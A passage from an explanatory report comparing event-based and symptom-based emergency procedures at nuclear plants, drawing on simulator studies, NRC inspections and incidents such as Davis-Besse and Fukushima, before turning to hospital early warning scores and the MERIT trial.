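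Restoring a function can also be risky. When core cooling is red, operators may restart the coolant pumps while the system is full of steam, a condition the pumps were not designed for. They may also quickly lower the pressure in the steam generators, which can chill the reactor vessel and threaten its integrity. Farley's engineers wanted operators to use such measures as little as possible, and called function restoration a "last line of defense" for multiple failures that the other procedures don't cover.

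Operators had to leave the event-based procedure if a tree turned red or orange, but Westinghouse wanted them to verify the reading first. Verification prevents a faulty sensor from interrupting a good recovery, but it also gives a crew a chance to explain away a true warning, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the hot drain pipe. Farley's computer display was designed to make verification easier by showing the path through each tree and the sensor readings behind it. The computer also took over the continuous checking that operators had done on paper and alerted them when a function's status changed.

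### Making the first actions safe under a wrong diagnosis

Combustion Engineering, another American reactor builder, handled the risk of misdiagnosis differently in its 1981 guidelines. Operators who believed they understood the event used the guideline written for it. Otherwise, they used a separate package organised by function, checked whether reactivity, heat removal, pressure and coolant inventory were under control, and looked up the remedies for any that were not.

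An operator who is confident in a wrong diagnosis will choose an event guideline, so the company tried to make the guideline's first steps harmless. It gave accidents with similar symptoms compatible immediate actions, which were due within about three minutes. If an operator confused two such accidents, these actions would still protect the functions threatened by the real one. The later steps were more specific, so operators began them only after reconfirming the diagnosis. An operator who could not confirm it could switch to the function-based package.

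The company had reason to check its event guidelines against the safety functions. In a set of existing emergency procedures, it counted 25 instructions on protecting equipment but only two on controlling reactor pressure. The procedures for a turbine trip, a loss of coolant flow and a broken steam line contained no pressure instructions. A procedure written for the right accident can therefore still omit instructions for a safety function.

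Canada's Point Lepreau plant also used two tracks, which Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*. One was for upsets whose cause the operators recognised and for which a specific procedure existed, and the other was built around critical safety parameters.

A new reactor can reuse the functions more easily than the actions. *Emergency Response Guideline Development* (Storrick, 2007) compared the 34 emergency procedures for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor with the needs of a proposed reactor called IRIS. Storrick kept the six status trees in the same order, but found that 16 of the procedures would need a significantly different approach because IRIS used different equipment. Another 14 could stay much the same, and the remaining four were unnecessary.

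### Russian and French versions

Procedures for Russian-designed pressurised water reactors, known as VVERs, have a more explicit hierarchy. According to the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Accident Management at Nuclear Power Plants with VVER Reactors* (2025), Russian plants keep both event-oriented and symptom-oriented procedures in force but give priority to the event-oriented set. Operators switch to the symptom-oriented set if they cannot identify the initiating event or if the event-oriented actions fail.

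Panels in the control room show the status of the safety functions throughout. If a function deteriorates badly enough, the operators must abandon both sets of procedures and work on restoring that function. For a milder problem, the emergency manager decides whether to switch. Farley's orange and yellow exits differ in a similar way.

The Russian list contains Farley's six functions in the same order. It also adds equipment operability, which comes first, and cooling for the spent fuel pool, which is a separate source of radioactive material. Farley's engineers derived their functions from the barriers around the reactor core, so their method could not have produced one for the pool. A set of functions can be complete for the hazard its designers started from and still not cover another hazard on the same site.

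The French state-oriented approach goes furthest in replacing event-based procedures. AREVA and EDF argue in their *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for a French-designed reactor proposed for Britain, that unlimited combinations of failures lead to a limited number of physical states. Operators therefore choose a strategy for the plant's current state, regardless of which failures caused it.

Farley's operators pick the function in the worst condition and restore it. In the French design, the combined condition of six functions determines a single strategy for the whole plant. Eight accident strategies apply when the coolant system is closed. One restores lost coolant by injecting as much water as possible while cooling the plant and lowering its pressure. A computer normally selects the strategy and sounds an alarm when a different one becomes appropriate. Operators can inspect how it made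 the selection, and can make the assessment by hand if the computer fails.

AREVA and EDF call this assessment a diagnosis, but it identifies the plant's condition rather than the cause. Operators and the computer repeat it throughout the emergency, so it can also catch the operators' mistakes. If someone shuts off a pump the plant needs, the readings should worsen and lead to a new strategy, even if nobody realises the pump was the problem.

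The French strategies are still partly event-based. One of the eight is for a burst steam generator tube, and there are separate strategies for a station blackout and for the fuel pool. The instruments also differ from Farley's. AREVA and EDF judge the coolant inventory by subcooling at the core outlet or by the water level in the reactor vessel, not by the pressuriser level.

The two designs also call for different responses to almost the same temperature. At Farley, operators start the most urgent procedure for saving the core when the temperature at the core exit reaches 1,200°F. In the French design, operators stop using the emergency procedures at 650°C (1,202°F), because that temperature means the procedures have failed to prevent core damage. They then prioritize protecting the containment and limiting the release of radioactivity.

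## Did symptom-based procedures make reactors safer?

Symptom-based procedures probably made reactors safer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The most convincing experiment would compare how many mistakes the same crews make in the same simulated accidents with each kind of procedure, but no such experiment appears to have been published. Analysts could also change only the procedures in a risk model and recalculate the chance of an accident, but the available risk studies changed many things at once. Serious accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of real emergencies before and after plants switched.

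### The missing simulator experiment

A fair experiment would need crews equally well trained in both kinds of procedure, since a crew with years of practice in one would do better with it. It would also need many runs. Suppose crews fail in 20% of simulated accidents with event-based procedures and in 10% with symptom-based ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs with each kind of procedure is roughly

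$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196.$$

A plant with 24 crews would have to put each crew through about eight simulated accidents with the old procedures and eight with the new. This would be expensive but feasible, and hospitals have run smaller trials of this kind on their crisis checklists.

Nuclear researchers mostly used their simulators to study other questions, such as how quickly operators respond or whether computerised procedures work better than paper ones. A 1994 study for the NRC tested crews on deliberately hard cases but had no comparison group using event-based procedures.

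### What 24 crews did at Paks

The Paks plant in Hungary came closest to supplying both halves of the comparison. Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues (2016), in *Upgrade of the Spent Fuel Pool PSA for NPP Paks*, describe about 200 simulator exercises from the early and mid-1990s, when crews there still used event-based procedures. Paks introduced symptom-based procedures for full-power operation in 2003. In 2005, after every crew had been through more than two rounds of refresher training, observers watched all 24 crews handle four accidents each, 96 exercises in total:

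- a medium-sized coolant leak with no high-pressure emergency pumps;
- a broken steam line that also cut off the water supply to the steam generators;
- several burst steam generator tubes, with a steam generator relief valve stuck open;
- a loss of normal power to the safety equipment, with the backup diesel generators impaired.

All four combine several failures, which is where symptom-based procedures should help most.

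About six observers attended each exercise and agreed on a joint record of what had happened. One of them traced the crew's route through a computerised copy of the procedures. The analysts then treated each procedure entry on the best route as a decision the crew could get wrong. They graded each decision on the wording of the procedure, on the displays and controls, and on anything else in the situation that hindered the crew. With three grades for each factor there are 27 possible combinations, and the exercises supplied error rates for ten of them:

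| Wording | Displays and controls | Other hindrances | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | None | 0.8% |
| Good | Fair | None | 2.1% |
| Good | Poor | None | 4.2% |
| Fair | Good | None | 3.6% |
| Fair | Fair | None | 6.6% |
| Fair | Good | Moderate | 8.3% |
| Fair | Good | Strong | 25% |
| Fair | Fair | Strong | 42% |
| Poor | Good | None | 12.5% |
| Poor | Fair | None | 14% |

With good displays and no hindrances, crews made about 17 times as many errors at poorly worded steps as at well-worded ones. Poor displays raised the error rate fivefold even at well-worded steps. Two plants with symptom-based procedures could therefore get very different results.

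Some of these rates probably come from very few observations. Five of them (4.2%, 8.3%, 12.5%, 25% and 42%) match multiples of 1/24, as they would if each came from a single decision that every crew faced once. If the 4.2% is one error in 24 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. The analysts had to approximate the rates for the 17 combinations they never observed, including the worst one, which they put at 100%.

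A decision error also does not necessarily lead to core damage. If an action requires five correct decisions in a row, each with error rate $q$, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-q)^5$. This is about 4% when $q$ is 0.8% and 17% when $q$ is 3.6%, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The procedures include later checks that give crews chances to correct their errors, but the exercises revealed little about how well those checks work. The analysts relied partly on expert judgement to estimate this.

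The older exercises don't provide a baseline for these numbers. Analysts had used them to build a decision tree that estimates the chance of failing at a whole task from influences such as its complexity, the crew's training and the time available, while the 2005 exercises produced error rates for individual decisions. Siklossy and colleagues report no matched set of accidents from the two periods, and the switch had also changed how the crews worked together. The results show that crews could use the new procedures in complicated accidents, usually with few errors where the steps were clear, but not whether the same crews would have done worse with the old ones.

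### Risk estimates before and after

A probabilistic safety assessment is a model that adds up the ways an accident could happen. In simplified form, it calculates

$$R = \sum_i f_i\,p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often a particular problem starts, such as a loss of cooling, and $p_i$ is the chance that the equipment and operators then fail to prevent damage. Better procedures should lower $p_i$.

Paks has such a model for its spent fuel pools, which hold used fuel under water. The plant replaced the event-based procedures for the pools in 2011, and analysts finished updating the model in 2015. They estimated the chance of fuel damage in one unit's pool at 4.36 in a million per year, counting internal faults, fires and floods. Siklossy and colleagues call this "quite comparable" to the estimate before the update.

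The procedures may still have made a difference. New data on pump failures had raised the estimated frequency of losing the pool's cooling fifteenfold, from about 0.004 to 0.06 a year. The analysts also doubled the average repair time for a burst pipe from 12 to 24 hours, added the loss of outside power as an event that could start an accident, and stopped treating related operator actions as independent.

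Each of these changes should push the estimate up. The new procedures could have offset the increases, but so could any of the analysts' other changes. They divided the year into different operating states, reworked the accident sequences and changed how they modelled valves that staff open by hand. Siklossy and colleagues state that they cannot separate out the effect of the new procedures.

The published 5%–95% uncertainty range for internal faults, 0.058 to 1.01 in a million, is also hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the loss of cooling alone accounts for about 3.6 in a million.

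Even a clean comparison for the pool would be an easy test of symptom-based procedures because, according to the analysis, the fuel would survive at least 24 hours after a loss of outside power in every operating state. Operators with a day usually have time to diagnose the problem, while the crew at Three Mile Island had about two hours before the core began to uncover.

*The Use of PSA for Development and Evaluation of NPP Dukovany* (Husták and Patrík, 2004) describes how analysts at the Dukovany plant in the Czech Republic used their risk model both to develop symptom-based procedures and to evaluate them. The Czech Nuclear Research Institute had re-evaluated the plant's risk based on the new procedures in 1997 and reported on implementing them in 2000. Those Czech-language reports are the most likely place to find an estimate of the effect of the procedures alone. Such an estimate would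 probably favor the procedures, because procedures that engineers have tuned with a model tend to look good when evaluated with the same model.

Analysts also have to supply risk models with a probability of human error. Suppose a type of leak happens once in 1,000 years and damages the core only if the crew fails to respond. If an analyst assumes that new procedures cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the calculated risk of core damage halves, from one in 10,000 per year to one in 20,000, entirely because of that assumption. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Use and Development of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2007), based on replies from 20 countries, still listed human reliability among the areas that needed more research.

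### What inspectors found in the new American procedures

American plants often implemented the new procedures badly. The NRC began auditing them in 1984, according to its *Task HF4*, a history of the programme. By April 1987 it had evaluated ten licensees and found serious shortcomings at eight, according to its *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987). These companies had departed from the approved technical guidelines without properly documenting the departures, and had not followed their own writing guides well enough. They had also tested the procedures and trained operators in them too little, and had failed to apply quality controls to the upgrade.

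In 1988 the NRC shifted the focus of its inspections from whether plants had kept their commitments to whether their procedures were technically sound and usable. It published the lessons from that year's inspections in NUREG-1358 in April 1989. A further round of inspections ran until September 1991. Some plants had fixed their problems by then, but most inspections still raised technical concerns (NRC, 1992). Inspectors found wrong or missing steps, misleading logic, too many jumps between procedures, and equipment that operators could not reach when they needed it. Some plants lacked suitable instruments for the actions their procedures required.

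These defects varied in seriousness. At Crystal River 3 in Florida, NRC inspectors found many technical and human-factors problems in 1988 but judged the procedures adequate for continued operation. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, an NRC team cited the company for not having adequate procedures.

The inspections can't show whether the new procedures were better or worse than the old, because inspectors had not examined the old ones in the same programme. Any kind of procedure can contain wrong steps, but a missing or unclear instrument is a bigger problem for a symptom-based one, because the operator has to act on the reading.

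In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. Its emergency procedure called for "feed and bleed" cooling once conditions reached a certain point. This meant pumping water into the reactor and letting hot water and steam escape through a valve. The crew did not start it when the plant reached that point, partly because the available instruments did not show the point clearly. They also wanted to use the time they thought they had left to restore the normal water supply. They succeeded, but the NRC questioned whether they would otherwise have started feed and bleed in time to save the core.

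Two other American plants, both in California, had emergencies that year that exposed gaps in their procedures. San Onofre Unit 1 had inadequate instructions for a loss of electric power. At Rancho Seco, the system that coordinates the plant's main controls lost power. The guidelines shared by plants of that design included a specific procedure for this failure, but Rancho Seco had left it out. The Rancho Seco emergency showed that plants still needed good instructions for particular faults, even with symptom-based procedures.

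The NRC also found that some operators failed to use the new procedures because they did not understand or trust them. Even a well-designed procedure would have had little effect in those cases.

### Why a better accident record would prove little

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weak evidence for the new procedures because meltdowns were already rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reactors suffer one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years with event-based procedures and half as many with symptom-based ones. A hundred reactors running for 20 years add up to 2,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of meltdowns is 0.4 with the old procedures and 0.2 with the new. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.4}\approx 67\%$ with the old procedures and $e^{-0.2}\approx 82\%$ with the new, so 20 years without a meltdown would only slightly favour the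 view that the new procedures are safer.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, argue for supplementing risk models with statistics on precursors, events that could have developed into serious accidents. Because precursors are more common than serious accidents, a fall in their number would be better evidence that reactors had become safer. It would not show whether symptom-based procedures were the cause, because plants changed so much else after 1979.

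Training, control-room displays and instruments improved in the same years as the procedures, partly because regulators told plants to coordinate the work. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and accredits their training. So if precursors halved over the 1980s, the procedures might account for most of the drop or hardly any of it.

The procedures changed in content as well as form. The NRC action plan item that required better procedures also required plants to reanalyse accidents. Paks wrote its procedures under Westinghouse's lead, and *Safety Analyses Supporting the Symptom Oriented Emergency Operating Procedures* sets out 11 main topics that a Hungarian research institute analysed for the procedures. New analysis can correct a bad instruction whether operators reach it by diagnosing the accident or by reading an instrument.

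Researchers might separate these effects by comparing plants that switched at different times. Paks, for example, changed its reactor procedures about two decades after the American reforms began. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, which would need detailed records of what else each plant changed. It might also show that the procedures have no fixed effect of their own, because they depend so heavily on the plant's displays and training.

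### How strong the case is

The case for symptom-based procedures rests mainly on engineering reasoning and on accidents in which event-based procedures worked badly. The US Department of Energy, which helped countries with Soviet-designed reactors write symptom-based instructions, stresses that operators save time because they don't have to find the cause first. At Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island in 1979, an instruction to keep injecting water whenever subcooling was lost would have protected the core if the crews had followed it.

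This is strong evidence that symptom-based procedures can prevent one important kind of accident, in which the crew misdiagnoses the cause but the instruments still show that the reactor needs cooling. The Paks exercises add moderate evidence that ordinary crews can follow such procedures when several things fail together. The evidence that the procedures lowered total risk is much weaker. Establishing that would require knowing how common such accidents are and how often the new procedures cause mistakes that crews would not otherwise have made.

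An action that fits the instrument readings can also create a new hazard. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project set up to investigate potential problems with symptom-based procedures for Russian-designed reactors. One problem was how and when to lower the pressure during a small leak. Another was the behaviour of a slug of water without boron, which could restart the chain reaction if it reached the core.

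## When do reactor operators still need a diagnosis?

Reactor operators still need a diagnosis when accidents that look alike on the instruments call for different actions. They may also need one when the procedures don't lead them to the right instructions, or when an instrument is wrong.

### Different accidents, same readings

In 1983, while American plants were still writing their symptom-based procedures, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines. Volume I*, by the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates, proposed ways of checking the new guidelines. The consultants accepted that the approach could work in theory, but they worried that very different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who watch only a few safety functions may misread the situation and respond badly.

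It is possible to state exactly when this matters. Suppose a pattern of readings $s$ could come from any accident in a set $X(s)$, and let $A(x)$ be the actions that are acceptable in accident $x$. Operators who know only the readings can be sure of acting well only if

$$\bigcap_{x \in X(s)} A(x) \neq \varnothing,$$

meaning that at least one action is acceptable in every accident that could have produced those readings. A loss of subcooling usually passes this test, because adding water is right for many kinds of leak. A burst steam generator tube fails it if the readings don't show which generator has burst, because the operators have to isolate that one and keep another in use.

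The consultants' remedy was to check the guidelines against operator action event trees. These are event trees that also record what the instruments would show at each stage of an accident and what the operators would need to do. A reviewer follows each path and asks whether the guidance would lead to the right action. If two paths would produce the same readings but require different actions, the writers can add another reading or find a step that is safe in both cases.

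*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency-procedure guidelines. Volume II* applied the method to Westinghouse's guidelines, using trees for the Zion 1 reactor in Illinois. The detailed procedures for restoring safety functions were unfinished, so it listed the features each would need and could not evaluate the final versions. Reviewers need a list of accident scenarios to apply the method, but operators don't need the list during an emergency.

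### A leak with no route to its procedure

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied how crews cope when the procedures fall short, in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, written for the NRC. They designed two kinds of emergency to strain the procedures and ran them on the training simulators of two plants, with up to 11 crews at each. They analysed 38 runs, searching the videotapes for things the crews did that no procedure step required.

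One emergency was a leak from the reactor into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure cooling system that extends outside the containment. At the second plant, it developed in four stages:

1. Two valves between the reactor and the low-pressure system began to leak.
2. A relief valve sent some of the radioactive water to a tank inside the containment. The tank burst, which made the accident look like an ordinary leak inside the building.
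3. Rising pressure broke a heat exchanger, and reactor water entered a separate system that cools plant equipment.
4. That system's surge tank overflowed onto the floor of the auxiliary building, outside the containment.

The plant had a procedure for this kind of leak. Crews could reach it from the procedure for ordinary leaks, through a step where they checked for radiation in the auxiliary building. But the researchers had timed the accident so that the overflow came late. Six of the nine crews reached the step before there was any radiation, and two had already moved to another procedure. When the radiation did appear, they had no reason under the rules to go back. Only one crew met the written condition for opening the right procedure.

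Most crews worked out the problem anyway. Five noticed early that conditions inside the containment were too mild for how fast the reactor was losing water. Seven checked what could be filling the tank and found abnormal readings in the residual heat removal system, even though the researchers had suppressed its alarm. All nine eventually identified a problem in that system, and at least seven acted to isolate the broken heat exchanger.

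In one crew that had particular trouble, a member saw that the tank had burst but never told the operator directing the procedures. That operator later decided not to isolate the heat exchanger, apparently because they mistakenly thought it already was.

Another crew ended up in a loop between two procedures. Reactor pressure was rising slightly, so the leak procedure sent them to a second procedure, which called for switching off some of the pumps adding water. The pressure then fell, and the second procedure sent them back to the first, which called for switching the pumps on again. Each instruction made sense for the current reading, but the pumps were only just keeping up with the leak, so the crew could have repeated the cycle indefinitely.

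The crew's technical adviser recognised the loop on the second pass and suggested leaving a pump off, so that pressure would still be falling when the crew reached the step that kept diverting them. An expert on the procedures later preferred restarting the pumps and ignoring the diversion, which would also have departed from the written criterion. Both solutions required the crew to understand the leak and how the procedures fitted together.

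### A leak that looked like cooling

The other emergency began with the loss of all water to the steam generators. The procedure required crews to open the pressuriser's relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, then close it. In the simulation, the valve kept leaking although its indicator read closed. The crew at Three Mile Island had faced a similar fault.

The leak was hard to see at first because the crews were cooling the plant quickly by releasing steam. Water contracts as it cools, so they expected the pressure and the pressuriser level to fall. Later the level began to climb while the pressure kept falling, which cooling could not explain. A steam bubble also formed in the reactor vessel, and the tank that collects the valve's discharge filled up. The procedures gave no guidance on finding the leak.

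At the first plant, five of the eight crews recognised it. One shift supervisor reasoned that the level could only behave like this if the leak was in the pressuriser, and the crew closed the backup valve before the tank burst. Another crew saw the same readings but suspected a separate fault for each symptom. They never closed the valve, and the tank burst.

Three of the ten crews at the second plant didn't need this diagnosis because they closed the backup valve at the same time as the relief valve, so they never faced the leak. They may have done this because the plant normally kept the backup valve closed at low pressure. A rule requiring crews to close both valves together would do well on the test above, since closing the backup valve does little harm whether or not there is a leak. However, one crew at the first plant hesitated to close it because the supervising operator feared it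 might not reopen.

Deciding whether to start emergency injection was harder. Crews at the second plant eventually restored water to the steam generators, but the cooling alone lowered the pressure and level so far that some procedure steps required injection. Most crews correctly judged that those steps did not suit the situation. Two crews judged the same while the relief valve was still leaking, because they initially attributed all the symptoms to the cooling. The readings were similar with and without the leak, so following the steps would have produced false alarms, while overriding them risked missing a real leak.

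### How much diagnosis is left

At least one crew in each emergency failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues put the overall failure rate at about 10% of crews, but this understates the difficulty of the leaking valve, which three of the eight crews at the first plant missed. With only eight crews, the true failure rate for that case could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The researchers chose unusually hard emergencies, so crews should do better in most others.

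Defenders of the procedures can argue that none of these mistakes would have destroyed the core. According to the study, crews who followed the instructions by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe damage. In the case of the leaking valve, they would have had to act when the water level in the reactor vessel fell below 40%. But the simulations ended well before that point, and one crew's level had fallen to 76%. The argument therefore relies on how the procedures should work, and waiting for those steps would have used up some of the safety margin.

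Better procedures could close some of the gaps, but adding a missing link may not be enough. The first plant's procedure for ordinary leaks had no link to the special one, though newer Westinghouse guidelines already included it. The second plant's procedure had the link, but eight of the nine crews could not use it. To prevent that, the procedure writers would have had to anticipate when each symptom would appear as well as which parts would fail.

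Understanding the accident also helped crews catch mistakes. In three runs of the loss-of-water emergency, a crew missed an instruction to change procedures. Each time, the crew noticed within two steps because they reached an instruction that did not fit the situation. Another crew found an error in the procedure itself, which would have sent them to the instructions for a burst steam generator tube if there was no sign of a burst.

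Roth and colleagues conclude that symptom-based procedures have greatly reduced but not ended the need for diagnosis. Their experiment is good evidence that the need remains, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the procedures reduced that need.

Later experiments at the Halden research simulator in Norway also found that crews had trouble when familiar symptoms were missing. Fourteen crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. One crew missed the researchers' time limit in the simple version, but half missed it in a harder version, where a steam line broke first and the usual radiation signals were absent. Crews had symptom-based procedures in both versions, but the harder one gave them much less evidence about which generator had the burst tube.

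### When the best moment to act depends on the accident

A reading can correctly show that the core is overheating but not when best to respond. *Effectiveness and adverse effects of reactor coolant system depressurization strategy* (2014) investigated this with a computer model of the Korean OPR1000 reactor. Operators of that reactor switch from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidance when the core exit temperature reaches 923 K (650°C), the same threshold as in the French design.

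The researchers compared four switching temperatures: 753, 838, 923 and 973 K. At the chosen temperature, the simulated operators opened a valve to lower the reactor's pressure. Lower pressure can allow tanks of cooling water to empty into the system. The researchers then looked at how long the reactor vessel lasted before the molten core broke through it.

| Accident | Time to vessel failure with no action | Switching temperature that delayed failure most |
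|---|---|---|
| Small coolant leak | 5.29 hours | 923 K (650°C) |
| Loss of electric power | 3.81 hours | 923 K (650°C) |
| Loss of all water to the steam generators | 2.40 hours | 753 K (480°C) |

The study suggests that event-based diagnosis may be better than a single symptom-based setpoint for severe accidents. The evidence is modest because it comes from one model of one reactor, and the four temperatures made no significant difference to how long operators would have to act before the vessel failed. A wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than choosing the best temperature would prevent.

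Defenders of symptom-based procedures could also accept the result and add another instrument reading. For example, the rule could use the lower temperature when water in the steam generators is low. The generators also dry out after a loss of power, so the rule would have to check the electricity supply too. Operators would then distinguish between the accidents without finding out what caused them.

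### When the instruments are wrong

Extra readings help only if the instruments work. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the tsunami of March 11, 2011 cut the power to most of Unit 1's instruments. That evening, staff used temporary power to get a water-level gauge working, and it showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analysis indicated that the core was already uncovered and melting.

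The gauge worked by comparing the water in the reactor with a reference column of water, which was supposed to stay full to a fixed height $H$. If $\Delta p$ is the pressure difference between them, $\rho$ the density of water and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, then in simplified form the water level is

$$h = H - \frac{\Delta p}{\rho g}.$$

If heat boils away the top two metres of the reference column, the pressure difference shrinks and the gauge reads two metres too high. The error grows as the reactor gets hotter, which is when operators most need the gauge. When workers recalibrated it in May, they found that the water was at least five metres below the top of the fuel.

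A trigger based on that water level would have missed the meltdown. The best defense of symptom-based procedures is that event-based ones would not have solved the problem, because operators diagnose accidents with the same instruments. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Accident Management Insights after the Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident* (2014) still recommends that guidance for severe accidents be entirely symptom-based.

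To deal with bad readings, the agency recommends giving staff other ways to get critical information and checking whether instruments can survive severe conditions. It also recommends paper copies of the guidance in case all power fails, and gives precalculated tables and graphs as an example of what would help. Its warning about instruments covers core exit thermocouples, which are used at Farley and in the Korean guidance. In some experiments, readings from these sensors did not represent the temperature of the fuel's metal casing.

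When instruments are unreliable, operators may need to diagnose a faulty gauge before they can use the procedure. At Unit 1, radiation rose in the reactor building on the same evening that the gauge showed the fuel covered. Comparing the two readings might have shown that the gauge was wrong, but only if someone was willing to doubt the more reassuring reading.

### When a crew would rather fix the fault

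Operators may also put off a response they dislike while they look for the fault, as the Davis-Besse crew did with feed and bleed cooling in 1985. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes how this search interrupted the procedure. Within about seven minutes of the reactor's shutdown, the steam generators had lost both their main and backup water supplies. An operator had pressed the wrong pair of buttons, both backup pumps had shut down after running too fast, and two valves would not reopen.

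The assistant shift supervisor was reading the emergency procedure aloud. At the check for water flow, the supervisor turned to the section on lack of heat transfer, then stopped following the procedure to find out why the backup system had failed. NRC's *Issue 122* explains that if both water supplies are lost and the crew cannot easily reopen the valves, feed and bleed is the only remaining way to remove the core's heat.

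Staff ran to locked rooms several floors below and opened the valves by hand in about three and a half minutes, while others worked on the pumps. The steam generators had essentially boiled dry before these repairs restored the water, but the plant reached a stable shutdown without major damage. According to NRC's *Issue 125*, the reactor's relief valve had also failed to close promptly after opening for the third time, which made the recovery harder.

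The crew prevented an accident without feed and bleed, which would have released radioactive water inside the containment. That outcome does not show that waiting was safe, because the crew could not know how long the repairs would take. A better defence of the procedure is that it contained the right fallback, and that clearer instruments and more practice would have made the crew readier to use it.

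Crews in the 1994 study held back for a different reason. In debriefings about the loss-of-water emergency at the first plant, six crews said they thought they had to wait for an explicit criterion. Following the procedure had disabled the automatic start of emergency injection, and a caution said that operators might need to start it themselves "if conditions degrade". Six of the eight crews considered injection or feed and bleed during the run, but only one favoured starting injection, and its technical adviser said to wait. A precise setpoint would have helped these crews, but the crew at Davis-Besse also needed to be willing to act on one.

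A crew with enough people can follow the procedure and look for the cause at the same time. During the coolant leak at the second plant, half of one crew continued with the emergency procedure while the other half searched for the leak. The two halves still had to coordinate. At one point the procedure required a cooling loop that the searchers had shut off, and the shift supervisor had to decide whether it was safe to turn it back on.

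## What happened when hospitals and computing tried the same idea?

Hospitals, online services and network security teams all use alarms that go off because something looks wrong, before anyone knows the cause. Hospitals have tested theirs in randomised trials. Nuclear plants apparently never tested their procedures this way. The hospital alarms identify patients in trouble fairly well, but the trials have not clearly shown that they save lives, probably in part because staff often don't respond. Online services adopted symptom-based alerts based on experience, while network security long relied mainly on lists of known attacks.

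### Scoring a patient with NEWS2

An early warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The UK's National Early Warning Score dates from 2012, and NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use the 2017 revision, NEWS2. Suppose a nurse checks a patient two days after an operation. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives these points:

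| Sign | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 5 prompts an urgent assessment and a total of 7 prompts an emergency one, so the nurse should call for help at once, even though no single reading scored the maximum of 3 points. The patient may have pneumonia, an infected wound or a blood clot in the lung. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, notes that a high score "does not provide a diagnosis".

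The Royal College of Physicians' (2017) report on the revision cites reviews in which totals like this one identified deteriorating patients better than rules based on one sign at a time. The score's designers still worried about patients with one extreme reading and otherwise normal signs. A pulse of 135 adds only 3 points, so NEWS2 separately requires checks at least every hour for any patient who scores 3 on a single sign.

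How early a warning comes depends on how often somebody takes the readings. Under the schedule in the Royal College of Nursing's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for adults*, a patient who scores 0 needs checking only every 12 hours. A patient who starts to deteriorate just after a check could go half a day before the score changes.

NEWS2 also relies on a diagnosis in one case, the choice between its two oxygen scales. The 2017 revision added the second scale for people with chronic lung disease whose oxygen levels are normally low. A saturation of 90% scores 3 points on the ordinary scale and none on the second.

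### The MERIT trial

MERIT, published in 2005, was the first large randomised test of calling an emergency team on signs like these. Its triggers were simpler than NEWS2's. Staff could call the team if they were seriously worried or if the patient had any one of several extreme signs, including more than 36 breaths a minute, a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. The patient in the table would not have met any of the numerical limits.

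The researchers randomised whole hospitals because a medical emergency team serves every ward. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) describes the design. After two months of baseline measurements in 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced a team and 11 carried on as before. The 12 spent four months training staff and displayed the calling criteria on posters and every ID badge. Over the next six months, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

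Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without. If the teams had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but these outcomes were rarer and varied more between hospitals than the researchers had expected. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

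There was also a problem with the response. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. No call came for the other 70%. Suppose a team prevents 30% of the bad outcomes among patients it reaches, but reaches only 30% of those at risk. The total then falls by

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%,$$

which happens to be the size of the difference in MERIT. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it shows how a useful team could look almost useless in a trial if staff seldom called it.

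More preparation might have helped. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing staff and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate. Long-term mortality among its patients was lower after the team began work. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because it comes from one hospital and one group of patients.

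Hospitals adopted medical emergency teams without waiting for better evidence. According to *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand*, all 12 hospitals assigned to have teams in the MERIT trial still had them in 2007, and five of the trial's other 11 hospitals had set one up by 2005.

### What newer trials found

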